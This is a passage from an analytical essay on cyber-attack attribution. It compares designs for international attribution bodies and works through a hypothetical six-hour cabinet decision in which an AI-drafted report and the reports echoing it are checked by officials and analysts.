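Leaders might find it easier to reject a false attribution if a trusted outsider had examined the evidence. Eichensehr compares three designs for an international body that would investigate attacks. One, from an Atlantic Council paper, is a council made up only of states. Another, from Microsoft, is a body of technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

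The third design excludes states. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study funded by Microsoft, proposes a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations. A small team, often fewer than ten people, would investigate a major attack at the victim's request. The other members would oversee the work and look for faults in the initial findings. The consortium would then publish its evidence with a confidence level and leave any punishment to others.

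Davis and colleagues exclude states from the consortium partly because governments often refuse to share the evidence behind their accusations. Governments also accuse others for political reasons, and would have an incentive to steer the consortium away from cases that exposed their own operations. But some attacks can't be attributed without intercepted communications or human sources. In those cases, the consortium would announce that it needed government intelligence, and a state could volunteer some. The consortium would therefore find accusations based on secret evidence the hardest to check.

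Davis and colleagues point to the Dutch-led inquiry into the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 as a sign of what an attribution body could achieve. The inquiry's published technical evidence persuaded many outsiders, although Russia rejected the findings. Bellingcat, an independent research group, added detail from public sources. The inquiry took years, and an attribution body would also be too slow for a decision due the same day, but it could correct a mistake before sanctions became permanent.

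No body of this kind appears to be operating in 2026, and the new UN mechanism is not a substitute. In ICT4Peace's *The Weaponization of Cyberspace* (2025), Paul Meyer criticises the mechanism's "accountability deficit" because it has no specific measure for holding states to account. Opinio Juris' *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026) proposes assessing whether states' public records in cyberspace appear consistent with international law, but says that many states, if not most, would be unwilling to accept mandatory assessments.

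Eichensehr sees advantages in the current system, in which companies, researchers and governments investigate separately. In June 2016, CrowdStrike accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee, months before the US government did, and other firms quickly confirmed the finding. Companies have a commercial reason to expose each other's mistakes. This check works only when the evidence is public and the investigators are independent, but most of the governments that have recently made joint accusations are close allies. Small states may depend on such allies. Tonga's delegate told the UN session that Tonga had made a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand after a 2025 attack on its health system.

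### Six hours to decide

Suppose a cyber attack cuts the power to country A's capital on a winter afternoon, during a dispute with country B. At 18:00 the prime minister receives an AI-drafted report. It concludes that a group called Grey Heron very likely carried out the attack for B's military. Three other reports also attribute the attack to B. At midnight the cabinet will decide whether to disable a military network in B.

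| Time | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00–18:10 | Software looks up every address, file hash and flaw | All are real, but one address belongs to a cloud provider with thousands of customers |
| 18:10–19:00 | An analyst reads the sources for the twelve main claims | Eleven hold up; the passage cited for Grey Heron describes an attack two years earlier |
| 18:10–20:00 | Officials trace the other three reports | Two repeat the AI draft; an ally says that its own does not, but won't reveal its source |
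| 18:10–23:00 | A specialist who has not seen the draft examines the malware | It resembles the tools of three groups, including Grey Heron |
| 18:30–24:00 | A asks B for the records of a server in B | B denies involvement and promises the records by morning |

By midnight, the four reports naming B have been reduced to one secret report from an ally and an ambiguous resemblance. On the scale described above, that gives the cabinet low confidence, so it leaves B's network alone. It makes no public accusation, asks the ally for a fuller briefing and orders a detailed comparison of the malware, which will take several days. If it raises its forces' readiness, it tells B why.

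None of these checks shows that B is innocent. If B did attack, waiting has delayed the punishment, but A's engineers could still restore power and shut out the intruders that night, because neither task requires knowing who they are. Waiting would be much more harmful if A had good reason to expect a second attack that it could stop only by disabling computers in B.

The checks would also help less if the attackers had copied Grey Heron's code into the malware. The citation could then be accurate, the specialist might find a strong match, and several AI models would probably agree. A cabinet with six hours would probably not discover the forgery in time, since specialists took about a month to discover the one in the 2018 Olympics attack. B's protection would then depend on whether A limited itself to steps it could later reverse.
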